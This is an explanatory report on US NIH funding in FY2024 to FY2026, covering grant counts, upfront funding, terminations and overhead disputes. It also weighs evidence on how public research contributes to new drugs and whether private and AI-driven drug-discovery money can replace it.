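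The size of the cut depends on the baseline. If Congress had repeated the FY2024 budget in FY2025 and FY2026, the NIH would have received about $95 million more over the two years than it did, a difference of 0.1%. That comparison understates the loss because salaries and supplies become more expensive. Assuming research costs rose by 3% a year, which is not an extreme assumption, the NIH would have needed about $4.4 billion more than it received to buy as much research as in FY2024. Adding all the money left unspent on terminated grants brings the loss to just under $5 billion. Lazarus may also have had public health agencies or medical insurance in mind, but neither funds the research Powell was talking about.

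The budget also stopped growing before Trump's second term. Congress raised it by 3% to 9% every year from FY2016 to FY2023 and has held it roughly flat since FY2024. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the FY2026 budget, adjusted for inflation in research costs, is 10.3% below its FY2003 peak. These figures give reasonable support to the claim that the United States has underfunded medical research, but several presidents and a dozen Congresses would share the responsibility.

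### Why the published totals differ

News reports put the NIH's FY2026 budget at $47 billion to $49 billion. The figures differ because the money comes from several sources and writers include different parts of it, so none is necessarily wrong. The running totals below use the Congressional Research Service's amounts.

| What the total includes | FY2026 |
|---|---|
| The main health appropriation for the NIH | $45.8 billion |
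| The above, plus a transfer between federal health programmes | $47.2 billion |
| The above, plus separately funded work on type 1 diabetes and toxic waste | $47.5 billion |
| The above, plus ARPA-H | $49.0 billion |

Most of the confusion over NIH budget figures comes from whether they include ARPA-H, which is legally part of the NIH but runs independently and is not one of its institutes. Bloomberg Government's *House Pitches HHS Funding at $111 Billion in Appropriations Bill* (2026) reported that House Republicans said in June they were holding the NIH at $48.8 billion. They were evidently adding ARPA-H to the $47.3 billion in their bill. Whether ARPA-H is included also explains why some people call the FY2027 request an 11% cut and others a 12% cut.

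AAMC's *House Passes FY26 Labor-HHS and Health Extenders Package* puts the FY2026 increase at $415 million, while the Congressional Research Service puts it at $458 million. Most of the difference is extra money for diabetes research, which Congress provides outside the annual appropriation.

These differences are small, but a reader who mixes the figures, taking $49.0 billion for one year and $47.2 billion for the next, will wrongly conclude that funding was cut by $1.8 billion.

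### Fewer grants from the same money

The best account of the changes in grants is AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), published on 15 October, two weeks after FY2026 ended. The NIH awarded roughly 64,000 grants to outside researchers in FY2024, just under 58,500 in FY2025 and about 56,600 in FY2026. It still obligated its entire grants budget in both FY2025 and FY2026. That budget was $35.2 billion in FY2026.

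AAMC has an interest in describing the damage as large, but it took its counts mostly from the NIH's public database and acknowledges that the agency committed all the money. The Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion for FY2025 from the agency's accounts. It found that the NIH had obligated at least 99.96% of the money in the accounts due to expire that September.

The number of competitive grants, which fund new projects or renew old ones after competing again, fell by 19% in FY2025. It recovered almost completely in FY2026, when the NIH awarded 15,680 grants, only 2% fewer than in FY2024.

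The total number of NIH awards kept falling even as competitive grants recovered, because most awards are yearly instalments of grants already running, and there were fewer of these. Subtracting the competitive grants from AAMC's totals leaves roughly 48,000 other awards in FY2024 and 41,000 in FY2026. Some of that drop reflects lost research, because a project that didn't start in FY2025 has no second year in FY2026. Some of it doesn't, because if the NIH pays for a whole project at the start, the work continues without a new award to count the following year. The fall in total awards from 64,000 to 56,600 is therefore a poor measure of how much research stopped.

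The share of applications for research project grants that won funding fell from 19% in FY2024 to 13% in FY2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). Part of the drop came from a 13% rise in the number of applications. Without that increase, the success rate would have been about 15%.

The NIH made a record 1,648 awards to early-career scientists in FY2026, but it did not give a success rate for the group when it announced the record. Their odds could have fallen if the number of applicants grew faster than the number of awards. FY2025 was a bad year for applicants as a whole, and the award count alone doesn't show whether early-career scientists' chances have since recovered.

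### How paying upfront reduces the number of grants

The same money funded fewer new grants mainly because of multiyear funding. The administration says it made this change for flexibility, since later budgets then carry fewer old commitments.

Suppose an institute has $50 million a year and awards five-year grants of $500,000 a year. If it pays for each grant one year at a time, it starts 20 grants each year and always has 100 running. Of the $50 million, $40 million goes to the 80 grants that began in earlier years and $10 million to the 20 new ones.

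Now the institute pays for every new grant upfront. It still owes $40 million for the 80 older grants, which leaves the same $10 million for new ones. But each new grant now costs $2.5 million at once, so the institute can start only four. A year later, 20 of the older grants have finished, which frees another $10 million, so it can start eight.

| Year | Older grants still paid yearly | New grants | Awards that year | Projects running |
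|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 52 | 64 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 36 | 60 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 9 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

By the fifth year the institute is back to 20 new grants, but it has started only 60 projects in five years instead of 100, and it will never start the other 40. The number of projects under way falls to 60 and doesn't return to 100 until year nine. That is too late for a student who wanted to join one of the laboratories that went unfunded in year three.

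Forty projects at $2.5 million each come to $100 million, the amount the institute has paid for future research by the end of the changeover. No money has disappeared, but the institute's new flexibility requires a one-time delay of research worth two years of its budget. The number of awards per year falls permanently from 100 to 20, although just as many laboratories are working as before.

The NIH has only partly switched to paying grants upfront. Its policy in 2025 was to set aside half of its competitive research project grant money for upfront payment. The AAMC estimates that it spent $964 million on upfront competitive project grants in FY2024, $2.1 billion in FY2025 and $1.9 billion in FY2026. Upfront grants made up 10%, 25% and 22% of competitive project grants in those three years.

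The type of grant also affects how much upfront payment adds to the first bill. More than half of the upfront grants in FY2026 were small exploratory grants lasting up to two years. Paying for two years at once roughly doubles the first bill, while paying for five years multiplies it by five. The R01, the NIH's standard grant for a full research project, made up only 15% of the upfront grants that year but took 42% of the money. Before FY2025, the agency seldom paid for R01s upfront.

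In the FY2026 appropriation, Congress barred the NIH from spending more on upfront grants than it had in FY2025, and lawmakers recorded their "strong concern" about success rates. The cap and the effect shown in year 2 of the table probably both contributed to the recovery in competitive grants. The NIH owed fewer instalments in FY2026 because it had started fewer projects in FY2025 and prepaid a quarter of them. If that explanation is right, the worst of the squeeze is over, unless the NIH shifts further towards upfront funding. But the White House's budget guidance for FY2028 favours longer grants with all the money set aside in the first year, and a bigger shift would start the same cycle again.

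### Late awards

In August 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the NIH had obligated $8 billion less between February and June than in the same months of 2024. It concluded that the health department had broken the 1974 law against withholding money that Congress has appropriated. The NIH then hurried to catch up, making nearly 7,700 competitive awards in the last three months of the fiscal year, more than half of the year's total.

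The next fiscal year began even more slowly. Parts of the government shut down from 1 October to 11 November 2025, and by the end of November the NIH had obligated about 5% of what it had by the same point in either of the two previous years. It awarded $1.2 billion in December and about $1.9 billion a month from January to March. At the end of March, competitive awards were still 54% below their level of two years earlier, but they had overtaken the FY2025 pace by the end of May. In August 2026, the NIH awarded $6.6 billion.

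Awarding a grant in August instead of February doesn't change the total budget for the year, but it can leave a laboratory without money to pay a technician in March. Universities use past award patterns to decide which research groups to support with their own money while they wait, and AAMC reports that the delays left them unable to tell until late in the year which projects would survive. It also reports interrupted experiments and trials, smaller research staffs and fewer graduate students, though it gives no totals. Late funding could plausibly have these effects, but no one has shown how much research was lost because of them.

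More delays may be coming. The NIH has to announce funding before scientists can apply for many kinds of grant, and the amount on offer was nearly 50% lower than in FY2024, according to a House committee amendment adopted in June 2026 and reported in ACOI's *HHS Spending Bill Clears Hurdle in House* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee now wants a monthly list of every grant whose next instalment is more than 14 days late, with the reason, which would at least make it harder to delay payments unnoticed.

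### Terminated grants and lost staff

The administration has also stopped grants that were under way. The Congressional Research Service counted 1,392 NIH grants terminated by 10 April 2026, with $539 million still unspent. The administration later reinstated many of them, so the lasting loss is smaller.

This is a little over 1% of the NIH's $47 billion budget, and the 1,392 grants are about 2% of the number the NIH awards in a year. But ending grants midway had been very rare. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a Supreme Court dissent that the NIH had done so fewer than six times in the 13 years before Trump's return. Scientists used to be able to count on all five years of a five-year grant, even though the NIH was never legally required to pay beyond the current year. Researchers who no longer trust that the money will continue may hesitate to hire for long projects. The unspent balance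 also understates the waste when a study stops halfway, because the work already done may be worth little if the study isn't finished.

The terminations included several programmes that bring students from under-represented groups into research. The House committee has asked the NIH to restore them. Congress has also required the administration to notify lawmakers when it ends a health department grant early, which makes terminations more visible but doesn't prevent them.

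The NIH has also shrunk. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 1,200 of the agency's jobs, largely by centralising purchasing, personnel and communications. An appropriation for research grants doesn't protect the jobs of the people who process them, and having fewer staff can further delay awards that are already late.

### The dispute over overhead payments

In February 2025 the NIH announced that it would cap what it pays universities for overhead (buildings and administration) at 15% of a grant's direct costs. Overhead accounted for $9.3 billion of the $33 billion that the NIH awarded in FY2024. A 15% rate on the remaining $23.7 billion would come to about $3.6 billion, so the cap would have cut overhead payments to universities by about $5.7 billion a year.

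Whether that counts as a cut in research depends on what the NIH would have done with the savings. The agency said it aimed to spend more on research itself, and $5.7 billion would pay for many more grants. But the money pays for laboratories and safety staff, and a university that can't cover those may not be able to use an extra grant. A 2025 study cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that most universities would lose 15% to 20% of their NIH funding if direct costs stayed the same.

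The cap has never come into force, so it hasn't yet taken $5.7 billion from universities, though it has cost them legal fees. Since 2018, Congress has used its annual appropriations to forbid the NIH to change its overhead rules. A federal court in Massachusetts permanently blocked the cap in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. The House committee rejected a 15% cap again in June. The Senate's bills would go further and hold agencies to the overhead rates that universities had negotiated by FY2024, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against the administration's science cuts.

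### The dispute over political review

Since November 2025 the NIH has changed how its institutes choose which applications to fund. Expert reviewers still score each one. About half of the institutes used to rely mainly on a payline, a cut-off score that normally decided which proposals they funded. The NIH has told them to move away from paylines and weigh the scores against the agency's priorities and budget. That gives officials more discretion, which they could use to rescue an unusual idea or to reward a fashionable topic.

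The White House budget office's proposed rule would add a check by political appointees. On 9 June the House committee did not adopt an amendment by Rosa DeLauro, its senior Democrat, that would have stopped agencies from using the money in the bill to carry out the rule. Congress later blocked the rule in the stopgap law, but only until that law expires on 11 December. Roll Call reports that in September the administration considered giving the budget office a direct say over NIH grants but dropped the idea after lawmakers objected. The Senate's bills address overhead in detail but would not block the rule.

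None of this changes how much Congress appropriates, but it could change which biological research gets done. Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, was asked what Congress could do about it and wondered "how do you put a lockbox around anything" when someone will always find a way in.

### What was known on 9 June 2026

Some of these facts were public when Powell and von Maltzahn spoke in Aspen, and others came months later. It would be unfair to judge either speaker by the later ones.

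A reporter who checked on 9 June would have found that no one had pulled tens of billions of dollars from the NIH. The FY2026 increase had been law for four months. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the Senate subcommittee that writes the NIH's budget, had opened a hearing on 21 May by praising it. The Congressional Research Service had reported that the NIH obligated nearly all of its FY2025 money. The House committee had released its FY2027 bill on 4 June, and approved it on the day of the session.

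The White House's request for a $5.2 billion cut was still before Congress, success rates had just fallen by a third, and the NIH was well behind on the current year's grants. In April the Congressional Research Service had written that it remained to be seen whether the agency would spend its full budget. If it hadn't, several billion dollars could have expired on 30 September without any vote. Powell's remark was conditional ("if we defund now") and reasonably described a risk. A headline or opening sentence that presents her remark as describing a completed cut is false.

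The news since then has mostly been better than she had reason to expect. The NIH caught up over the summer, committed all its funds, and awarded nearly as many competitive grants as before, within 2% of the old number. The Senate's bill would increase its budget by five times as much as the House's. The 11 December deadline for both the temporary budget and the block on political review could still change this.

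## What public research money adds to new drugs, and whether private money can replace it

Almost every new drug draws on research that the NIH paid for. But if Congress permanently cut the agency's research grants by a tenth, there would probably be only about two fewer new drugs a year, and not until the late 2040s. Both findings come from careful work, though people who quote one tend to omit the other. They can both be true because a drug that draws on a piece of research might have been developed without it.

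Companies could afford to make up a cut of that size. Some private money comes in when federal grants fall, but it funds different work on different terms, and the sponsor often owns the results.

### Nearly all drugs, or one in ten

In *Written Testimony* to the House of Representatives, Ginexi (2026) wrote that NIH-supported work had contributed to 354 of the 356 new drugs the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019. Ginexi argued that cutting this funding would end the drug pipeline, not just slow it.

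The count is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The count includes any drug for which the NIH funded published research on the drug or the protein it acts on. The agency has funded so much biology for so long that almost any protein a company might choose would meet that test. The 354 drugs include some that would never have existed without the NIH and others whose makers relied little on its research.

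The NIH's contribution to the same drugs can also look marginal when measured by patents. According to *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs approved 2010–2019*, the agency spent more than $187 billion on research related to these drugs, or about $525 million each, but only 10.9% of them had an NIH-funded patent that could keep competitors off the market. Earlier studies that looked for government or university patents found them for about 9% of drugs. Most of the NIH's money goes into knowledge that companies use for free, and little goes into inventions they have to license. Patent counts miss nearly all of that knowledge, but the spending total includes all related research, even if it didn't contribute to a drug.

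### The drugs that a smaller NIH might have missed

Economists Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li of MIT, Matthew Clancy of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Bhaven Sampat of Johns Hopkins University looked for a better test. They asked which drugs had links to grants that the NIH would not have made with a smaller budget. The journal *Science* published their study in September 2025, while Congress was considering the president's request to cut the NIH's budget by 40%.

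Reviewers score each application to the NIH, and for most of the agency's history those scores largely decided which projects it funded. The economists used the scores of grants awarded between 1980 and 2007 to identify the lowest-ranked 40%, which they called "at risk" because these grants would have lost funding first if the budget had been 40% smaller. This assumes that every institute would have lost the same share of its budget, which Ars Technica's *Study: Planned budget cuts would hurt drug development badly* rightly calls a big simplification. The White House's requests would have closed some institutes and spared others.

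The economists then traced the patents on 557 drugs that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2023 back to the grants. All were small molecules, compact chemical compounds that patients usually take as pills. A patent had a direct link if it acknowledged that a grant had supported the invention, and an indirect link if it cited a paper whose authors had NIH funding. The counts below come from Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

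| What the drug's patents contain | Drugs, out of 557 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An acknowledgement of NIH support | 40 | 7% |
| An acknowledgement of an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |
| A citation of NIH-funded research | 331 | 59% |
| A citation of at-risk research | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of all citations to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |

Sanofi's Cerdelga, a pill for the inherited disorder Gaucher disease, has a direct link to an at-risk grant. Gilead's HIV drugs Emtriva and Truvada have indirect links, as does the leukaemia drug Gleevec. Most news reports led with the 51% figure. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* (2025) reported that 59.4% of the drugs would have lost citations, but that is the share citing any NIH-funded work, at-risk or not.

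#### Why a citation is not proof

American law obliges inventors to disclose earlier work that they know bears on their claim. A patent may therefore cite a paper because the invention rests on it, to give background, or to show that the new molecule is different. The economists warn that a citation doesn't mean "that the drug in question could never have been developed in its absence". Even where a finding was essential, a charity or a foreign government might have paid someone else to make it a year or two later.

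The 51% also depends on how many papers each drug's patents cite. If at-risk grants produced 40% of NIH-funded papers, and inventors cited papers regardless of the grant's score, a drug whose patents cite one NIH-funded paper would have a 40% chance of being linked to an at-risk grant. If its patents cite four, the chance that at least one came from an at-risk grant would be 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). In the study, 331 drugs had patents citing NIH-funded work, and 286 of them (86%) had patents citing at-risk work. The 51% is therefore about what chance would produce if the patents for each of those 331 drugs cited roughly four NIH-funded papers.

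By the same calculation, a 20% budget cut would have touched 59% of those 331 drugs, or about a third of all the drugs in the study. That does not mean the country would have lost a third of its new medicines. The 51% figure is good evidence that lower-ranked grants have wide influence, but a poor estimate of how many drugs would have been lost.

The economists addressed this problem in the last row of the table. If at least a quarter of a drug's citations lead to at-risk research, its makers probably relied on that research more heavily, and 65 drugs meet this standard. The threshold is arbitrary. A drug can miss it even if one of its citations was to the discovery that made it possible, because its inventors also cited 50 routine papers. Still, 12% is a more sensible figure than 51% for the share of drugs that a 40% cut would have put in serious doubt.

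#### What the lower-ranked grants were worth

The drugs linked to at-risk grants appear to be as valuable as other drugs, so cutting those grants could have meant losing important medicines. Clancy reports in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that the economists found no evidence that these drugs were of lower quality, and Times Higher Education's *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* (2025) describes them as "no less valuable or impactful than others".

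The direct links suggest the same thing. At-risk grants account for 14 of the 40 drugs whose patents acknowledge the NIH, or 35%. If the scores had no bearing on which grants led to drugs, the expected share would be 40%, or 16 drugs. With so few cases, the true share could easily be 25% or 50%, but there is no sign that the lowest-ranked grants were unproductive.

Earlier research on peer review makes this less surprising. One team had found that funded grants with better review scores tended to produce more citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) re-analysed the same data, covering 102,740 funded grants that had scored in the top fifth, and concluded that the scores were a poor guide to which grants would be productive.

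A cut therefore can't remove only the worst projects, because nobody can identify them in advance. This counts against the idea that the NIH's last dollars achieve much less than its first. It also supports a criticism made by Lauer, who ran the agency's grants to outside researchers and thinks the competition for them wastes scientists' time. The months scientists spend trying to earn high scores are even harder to justify if the scores predict so little.

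#### What the study leaves out

Most of the omissions make the NIH look less important than it is. The study excludes vaccines, gene and cell therapies and other biologics (drugs made from living cells), as well as medical devices, diagnostic tests and surgical techniques. It leaves out grants made after 2007, some of which must have influenced drugs approved by 2023. It also can't count the scientists who would never have trained with fewer grants available.

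The direct links are especially incomplete. More than 90% of the patents in the FDA's register of approved drugs don't acknowledge government funding, but laboratory managers have indicated in surveys that public science informs over 40% of industrial research projects.

The largest gap is the earlier research behind a cited paper. Brian Druker, who helped to develop Gleevec, told Fierce Biotech that even finding the cancer's faulty gene had required earlier work on staining chromosomes, mapping genes and cloning them. A patent on a pill doesn't cite all of that work. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better research funding, gives the example of the first gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, whose patents don't cite Francisco Mojica's 1992 work on the bacterial DNA behind the CRISPR technique. The example fits less well with worries about American leadership, because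 Mojica worked in Spain and a Boston company, Vertex, still brought the treatment to market.

Azoulay and Sampat have received NIH money and sit on an NIH working group, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. Their method is transparent enough that these ties matter little. A bigger problem is that few outsiders can check the work, because the NIH rarely shares its scores and can veto what researchers publish from them. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis "seriously, even if they don't take it literally", which seems about right.

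### What an extra dollar buys

An estimate of how many drugs would be lost to a funding cut has to separate the effect of funding from everything else that changes with it. This is hard because the NIH gives more money to fields that look promising, and those fields would produce more drugs anyway.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by using rigid rules in the NIH's review process, which sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to how promising either is. It compares areas that gained from these rules with areas that did not, and counts the patents that companies took out on work connected to the grants. An extra $10 million from the NIH led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents. An early summary of the project, NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015),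 put the gain at 3.1 patents in the area that received the money.

Most of this influence comes through published papers. SSTI, an organisation that promotes research-based economic growth, summarises a 2017 study of 365,380 NIH grants. About 8% of the grants led directly to a patent, usually held by a university or hospital, while 31% produced research that private companies cited in their own patents.

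However, patents are a weak measure of benefit to patients, since most never lead to a drug. In *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, legal scholar Ouellette (2018) points out that the true return could be higher than the patent figures imply if companies build on research they don't cite, or lower if they cite research that didn't influence them. Ouellette thinks the effect on private patenting is better established than any estimate of what those patents are worth to society.

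Campaigners often use a simpler figure, the economic output generated by each dollar that Congress gives the NIH. Ginexi put it at $2.46, and Fierce Biotech cited an estimate of $2.56. These figures measure wages and purchases as the money passes through the economy, so they would be much the same even if the research helped no patients.

### The Congressional Budget Office's forecast

The best available forecast comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of proposed policies for Congress. In July 2025, it answered questions from four Democratic-caucus legislators in a letter, *How Changes to Funding for the NIH … Would Affect the Development of New Drugs*, which examines a permanent 10% cut.

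The NIH pays outside researchers for preclinical work, meaning everything before tests in people. Drawing on the patent study and several others, CBO estimated that cutting this funding by 10% would eventually leave 4.5% fewer drug candidates ready for Phase 1 trials. The drop would take 12 years to reach its full size, and an average drug takes another seven years to get from Phase 1 to approval. CBO put these figures into its model of drug development and compared the result with the roughly 44 drugs a year it expects without the cut.

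| Decade after the cut | Drugs expected without it | Drugs lost |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 440 | 1 |
| Second | about 440 | 9 |
| Third | about 440 | 20 |

Over 30 years the country would lose 30 drugs out of about 1,300, or a little over 2%. From the third decade on it would lose two a year. Unlike the study in *Science*, CBO's model covers biologics.

The cut that CBO examined is close to the White House's FY2027 request, which would reduce NIH funding by about 11%. Congress has made a smaller cut in real terms. If research costs rise by 3% a year, the FY2026 budget buys about 5% less than the budget of two years earlier. If that loss became permanent, CBO's ratio would imply about one fewer new drug a year by the late 2040s.

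There is no official estimate of how the 40% cut that Congress rejected would have affected new drugs. CBO declined a request to estimate the effect of cuts of 35% to 38% because they have no precedent; the largest drop in the NIH's recent history was 5%, in FY2013. Even so, if the estimate for a 10% cut is scaled up, a 40% cut would reduce the number of new drugs by 18% to 20%, or about 100 to 110 of the 557 in the *Science* study. That is more than the 65 drugs with heavy links to at-risk research and far fewer than the 286 with any link.

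#### How far to trust the forecast

CBO did not quantify cuts to the trials that the NIH supports, to the agency's own laboratories or to the training of scientists, all of which would make the loss larger. Cuts to trials would also have an effect sooner, because those drugs are already being tested in patients. CBO also did not consider whether drug companies would spend more on early research in response, which could make the loss smaller. It could not say whether the projects that lost funding would be better or worse than average, though the work on peer-review scores suggests they would be about average.

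The model counts drugs but doesn't measure how good they are, so losing the next Gleevec counts the same as losing the sixth pill for one condition. Cutler and Glaeser (2025), in *Cutting the NIH*, tried to value the health at stake and put the social cost of the proposed cuts at about $8 trillion, 16 times what the government would save. Any such estimate depends on how many medicines would be lost and what each is worth, and nobody knows either well for a cut this large. Even if the true ratio were a quarter of theirs, the cuts would cost society four times what the government saved.

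CBO's figures can also be used to estimate a rough public cost per drug. The NIH spent $43 billion on research and development in 2020, of which about 80% went to outside researchers and about 80% to preclinical work. If the two shares overlap evenly, outside preclinical research received about $27.5 billion. A tenth of that, $2.75 billion a year, yields two drugs a year, so each costs the public about $1.4 billion. Companies then pay for most of the trials. The public cost is high, but the money also produces knowledge unrelated to drugs, and a good medicine can be worth far more than $1.4 billion to the people who take it.

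The same letter gives some support to the view that the real obstacles come later. CBO estimated that if the FDA took nine months longer to review new drug applications, the added cost of development would deter 3 drugs in the first decade and 10 in each of the next two. The total over 30 years would be 23 drugs, compared with 30 for the NIH cut, but the losses would begin sooner. Speeding up reviews by nine months might not add as many drugs as the delay would deter, but it would cost much less than $2.75 billion a year.

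### What the delay means for being "left behind"

CBO estimates that a cut made in 2026 would result in about one fewer drug by 2036. Azoulay similarly told Fierce Biotech that the effects would start in roughly 15 years and accelerate from there. NIH cuts would therefore act too slowly to make the United States fall behind in new medicines by 2030. If American companies lose ground by then, it will be for other reasons, perhaps slower trials or stronger competitors.

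The loss might never be visible in the number of approvals. If drugs arrive more or less at random, at an average of 44 a year, the total for a decade will commonly be 20 above or below 440 by chance. That is as large as the effect CBO expects in the third decade. Approval figures would therefore provide little evidence against a politician who cut the NIH's budget by a tenth, or in favor of one who restored the money.

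The approval count is also an odd measure of national leadership, because the FDA approves drugs from all over the world and foreign companies build on NIH-funded findings too. Gleevec came from Novartis, a Swiss company, and Cerdelga from Sanofi, a French one. This makes the case for the NIH stronger as an argument about health than about US leadership.

AI could shorten the delay between funding cuts and their effect on new drugs. The 12 years before the full effect reaches Phase 1 include the time companies need to turn a biological finding into a molecule fit for testing. If software cut the usual three to five years for finding and refining a molecule to one year, the loss of discoveries would reduce the number of drug candidates two to four years sooner, though trials and review would still take another seven years.

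When funding falls, the country loses staff and start-ups long before the number of new drugs drops. If leadership means having the best people and the newest companies, a short period of low funding could weaken that lead.

### What happens when federal grants fall

In 2004 the Defense Department's research agency cut its funding of university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were already spending more on university research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) uses this episode to introduce the most detailed test so far of whether private money replaces lost public funding.

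They obtained records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including everyone each grant paid, and linked these people to their tax records, patents and publications. They looked for narrow federal programmes, such as one for heart disease research, whose total funding fell suddenly by at least 40% and later recovered. They compared scientists who depended on those programmes with others whose fields never had such a cut.

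| Outcome for an affected researcher | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that attract any | up 29% |
| Chance of starting or joining a brand-new high-tech company | down about 80% |
| Publications | down about 15% |
| Chance of being named on a patent | roughly doubled |
| Chance of still working at a university | down about 30% |

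Private funders increased their support by 29%, but this replaced only part of the lost money. About 80% of these researchers' funding came from the federal government. Even if all the rest had been private, the increase would have equaled less than 6% of their original budgets. Other sources, such as state governments and the universities themselves, gave no more than before.

The researchers published fewer papers, with the largest drops in basic research, highly cited papers and leading journals. The extra patents were of lower quality, with fewer later citations and a narrower range of uses, and companies were much more likely to own them. When a company owned a patent, it had also funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected from random matching.

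Babina and colleagues think ownership explains the pattern better than a shortage of money, because a shortage should have reduced patents too. A federal grant generally leaves researchers free to publish a discovery or build a company on it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed Google's search method on a federal grant as Stanford students and could then use it to start their company. Corporate sponsors ask for more control over the results. In one contract with New York University's medical school, the company owns the results and treats them as confidential, and the university may use them only for its own research and teaching.

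Several of the study's findings support the view that the loss of money caused the effects. Before the cuts, the affected researchers were following the same trend as the others. Patents and start-ups in the related industries as a whole didn't change, so the programmes weren't losing money because their fields were in decline. Researchers who had won a grant shortly before a cut were affected much less. In the 27 cases where funding suddenly rose, the effects were the opposite.

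The 80% drop in researchers working at start-ups is from a small base. In a normal year about 23 in 10,000 of these researchers worked at a new high-tech company, and after a cut about 5 in 10,000 did. Babina and colleagues calculate that if the same held at all American universities, an average shock would mean around 1,000 fewer high-tech start-ups, or 2.4% of a year's total. The fall in the total number of publications is less certain, because it loses statistical significance under some reasonable ways of calculating the error, but the fall in basic and highly cited papers remains significant.

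These cuts also differ from a cut to the whole NIH. Each was temporary and affected one narrow field, which could be in any of the sciences. A heart researcher who lost one programme could look for another, and corporate sponsors could concentrate on the few laboratories in trouble. Both would be harder if every field lost money at once, so the harm would probably be greater. However, a permanent cut announced years in advance would give universities more time to adapt.

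### Whether public money displaces private money

Critics of government research have long argued that it pays for work companies would otherwise do themselves. If so, companies would expand their research when the NIH shrank, and the public would lose little. Some of Babina and colleagues' findings fit this argument, since companies increased their funding of university laboratories when the government withdrew.

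By contrast, the study of patents per NIH dollar found a net increase in companies' patents in areas that received extra money. There would have been no such increase if public grants merely displaced private research, and Ouellette notes the lack of any measurable "crowding out". Companies seem to build on NIH-funded discoveries and do more research when there are more of them. ITIF, the think tank behind the fullest version of the warning, likewise describes public and private research as parts of a single system.

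Patents rise after a cut in one study and fall in the other, but the two studies count different patents. Babina and colleagues counted patents that name university researchers as inventors, and sponsors push for more of these. The earlier study counted patents that companies take out after using publicly funded science, and these fall when there is less such science to use. A cut could easily cause both changes at once, with university offices reporting more patents while the industry had fewer discoveries to build on.

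Both studies measure fairly small changes in a system that was otherwise well funded. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that the earlier work was about "small changes at the margin". Companies that have always relied on the NIH might behave differently if it lost 40% of its budget.

Drug companies have enough money to replace a smaller cut. CBO reports that businesses spent $116 billion on pharmaceutical research and development in 2022. About $76 billion went to trials and other late-stage work and about $40 billion to preclinical research, more than the roughly $34 billion that the NIH spent on preclinical research in 2020. To replace the $2.75 billion in CBO's scenario, companies would have to raise their preclinical spending by about 7%.

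Private companies are unlikely to fund the same research that public money does, because competitors can use whatever a company publishes. A company can keep a finding secret, but then ten companies may each have to pay for the same discovery, and nobody outside can check it.

Private sponsors also pay for basic science. Babina and colleagues cite evidence that private and federal funders devote similar shares of their money to it, though private funders often choose questions with a practical problem in mind. In their own data, privately funded papers are cited nearly as widely as federally funded ones, but the private category includes charities, which may not want to own the results.

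Sponsors also tend to fund projects more readily than the institutions that make projects possible. The National Academy of Medicine's *Government funded health and biomedical research is irreplaceable* emphasises laboratories and research training, which the government took on when it decided to support science nationwide. A company can hire biologists the NIH has trained, and it has little reason to train its own when most of them may leave for competitors.

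### Where the money for AI drug discovery goes

AI has brought a lot of new capital into early drug research. Isomorphic Labs, a London company that Demis Hassabis founded within Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2021, has raised the largest sums. It raised $600 million in March 2025. In 2026 it announced another $2.1 billion on 12 May and $5 billion on 17 November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the total at $7.7 billion. The company has not yet started a human trial.

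The November round alone is almost as large as the $5.2 billion the White House wants to cut from the NIH's budget in FY2027. But investors put up their $5 billion once, for a company to spend over several years, while the cut would recur every year. The full $7.7 billion would fund the NIH for about two months.

Isomorphic plans to spend the November money mainly on its drug design engine (a set of AI models that predict how molecules behave), its own drug candidates, which so far focus on cancer and immune disorders, and the staff and systems for running trials. Most of this spending is on the stages from finding a molecule onwards in the earlier table of drug development. The models don't replace the biologists who find new targets.

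Some of the money will go to earlier stages of research. Isomorphic Labs says it is gathering partners to study the mechanisms of disease, and Hassabis speaks of "deepening our systemic disease understanding". The NIH pays for this kind of knowledge, and a company with $5 billion could produce a good deal of it. But Isomorphic describes both its design engine and its AI agents as proprietary, and it did not commit in its announcement to publishing what it learns about disease.

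Companies sometimes publish major work. In 2024, Isomorphic and Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, in *Nature*. Isomorphic's later design engine also estimates how tightly a compound will bind to its target, but the company keeps it for itself and its partners. That is a sensible choice for a business whose investors expect a return, but it means university biologists and rival companies can't build on the engine as they could on published work.

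Lila, which was reportedly seeking $2 billion around the time of the Aspen session, has a similar reason to keep its best results private. Its investors and Isomorphic's are betting that a company can own a better way of finding drugs. If they are right, private money may produce more medicines than CBO's model predicts, because the model is based on past drug development. The companies would then need more new targets, so cutting the research that finds them would do more harm.

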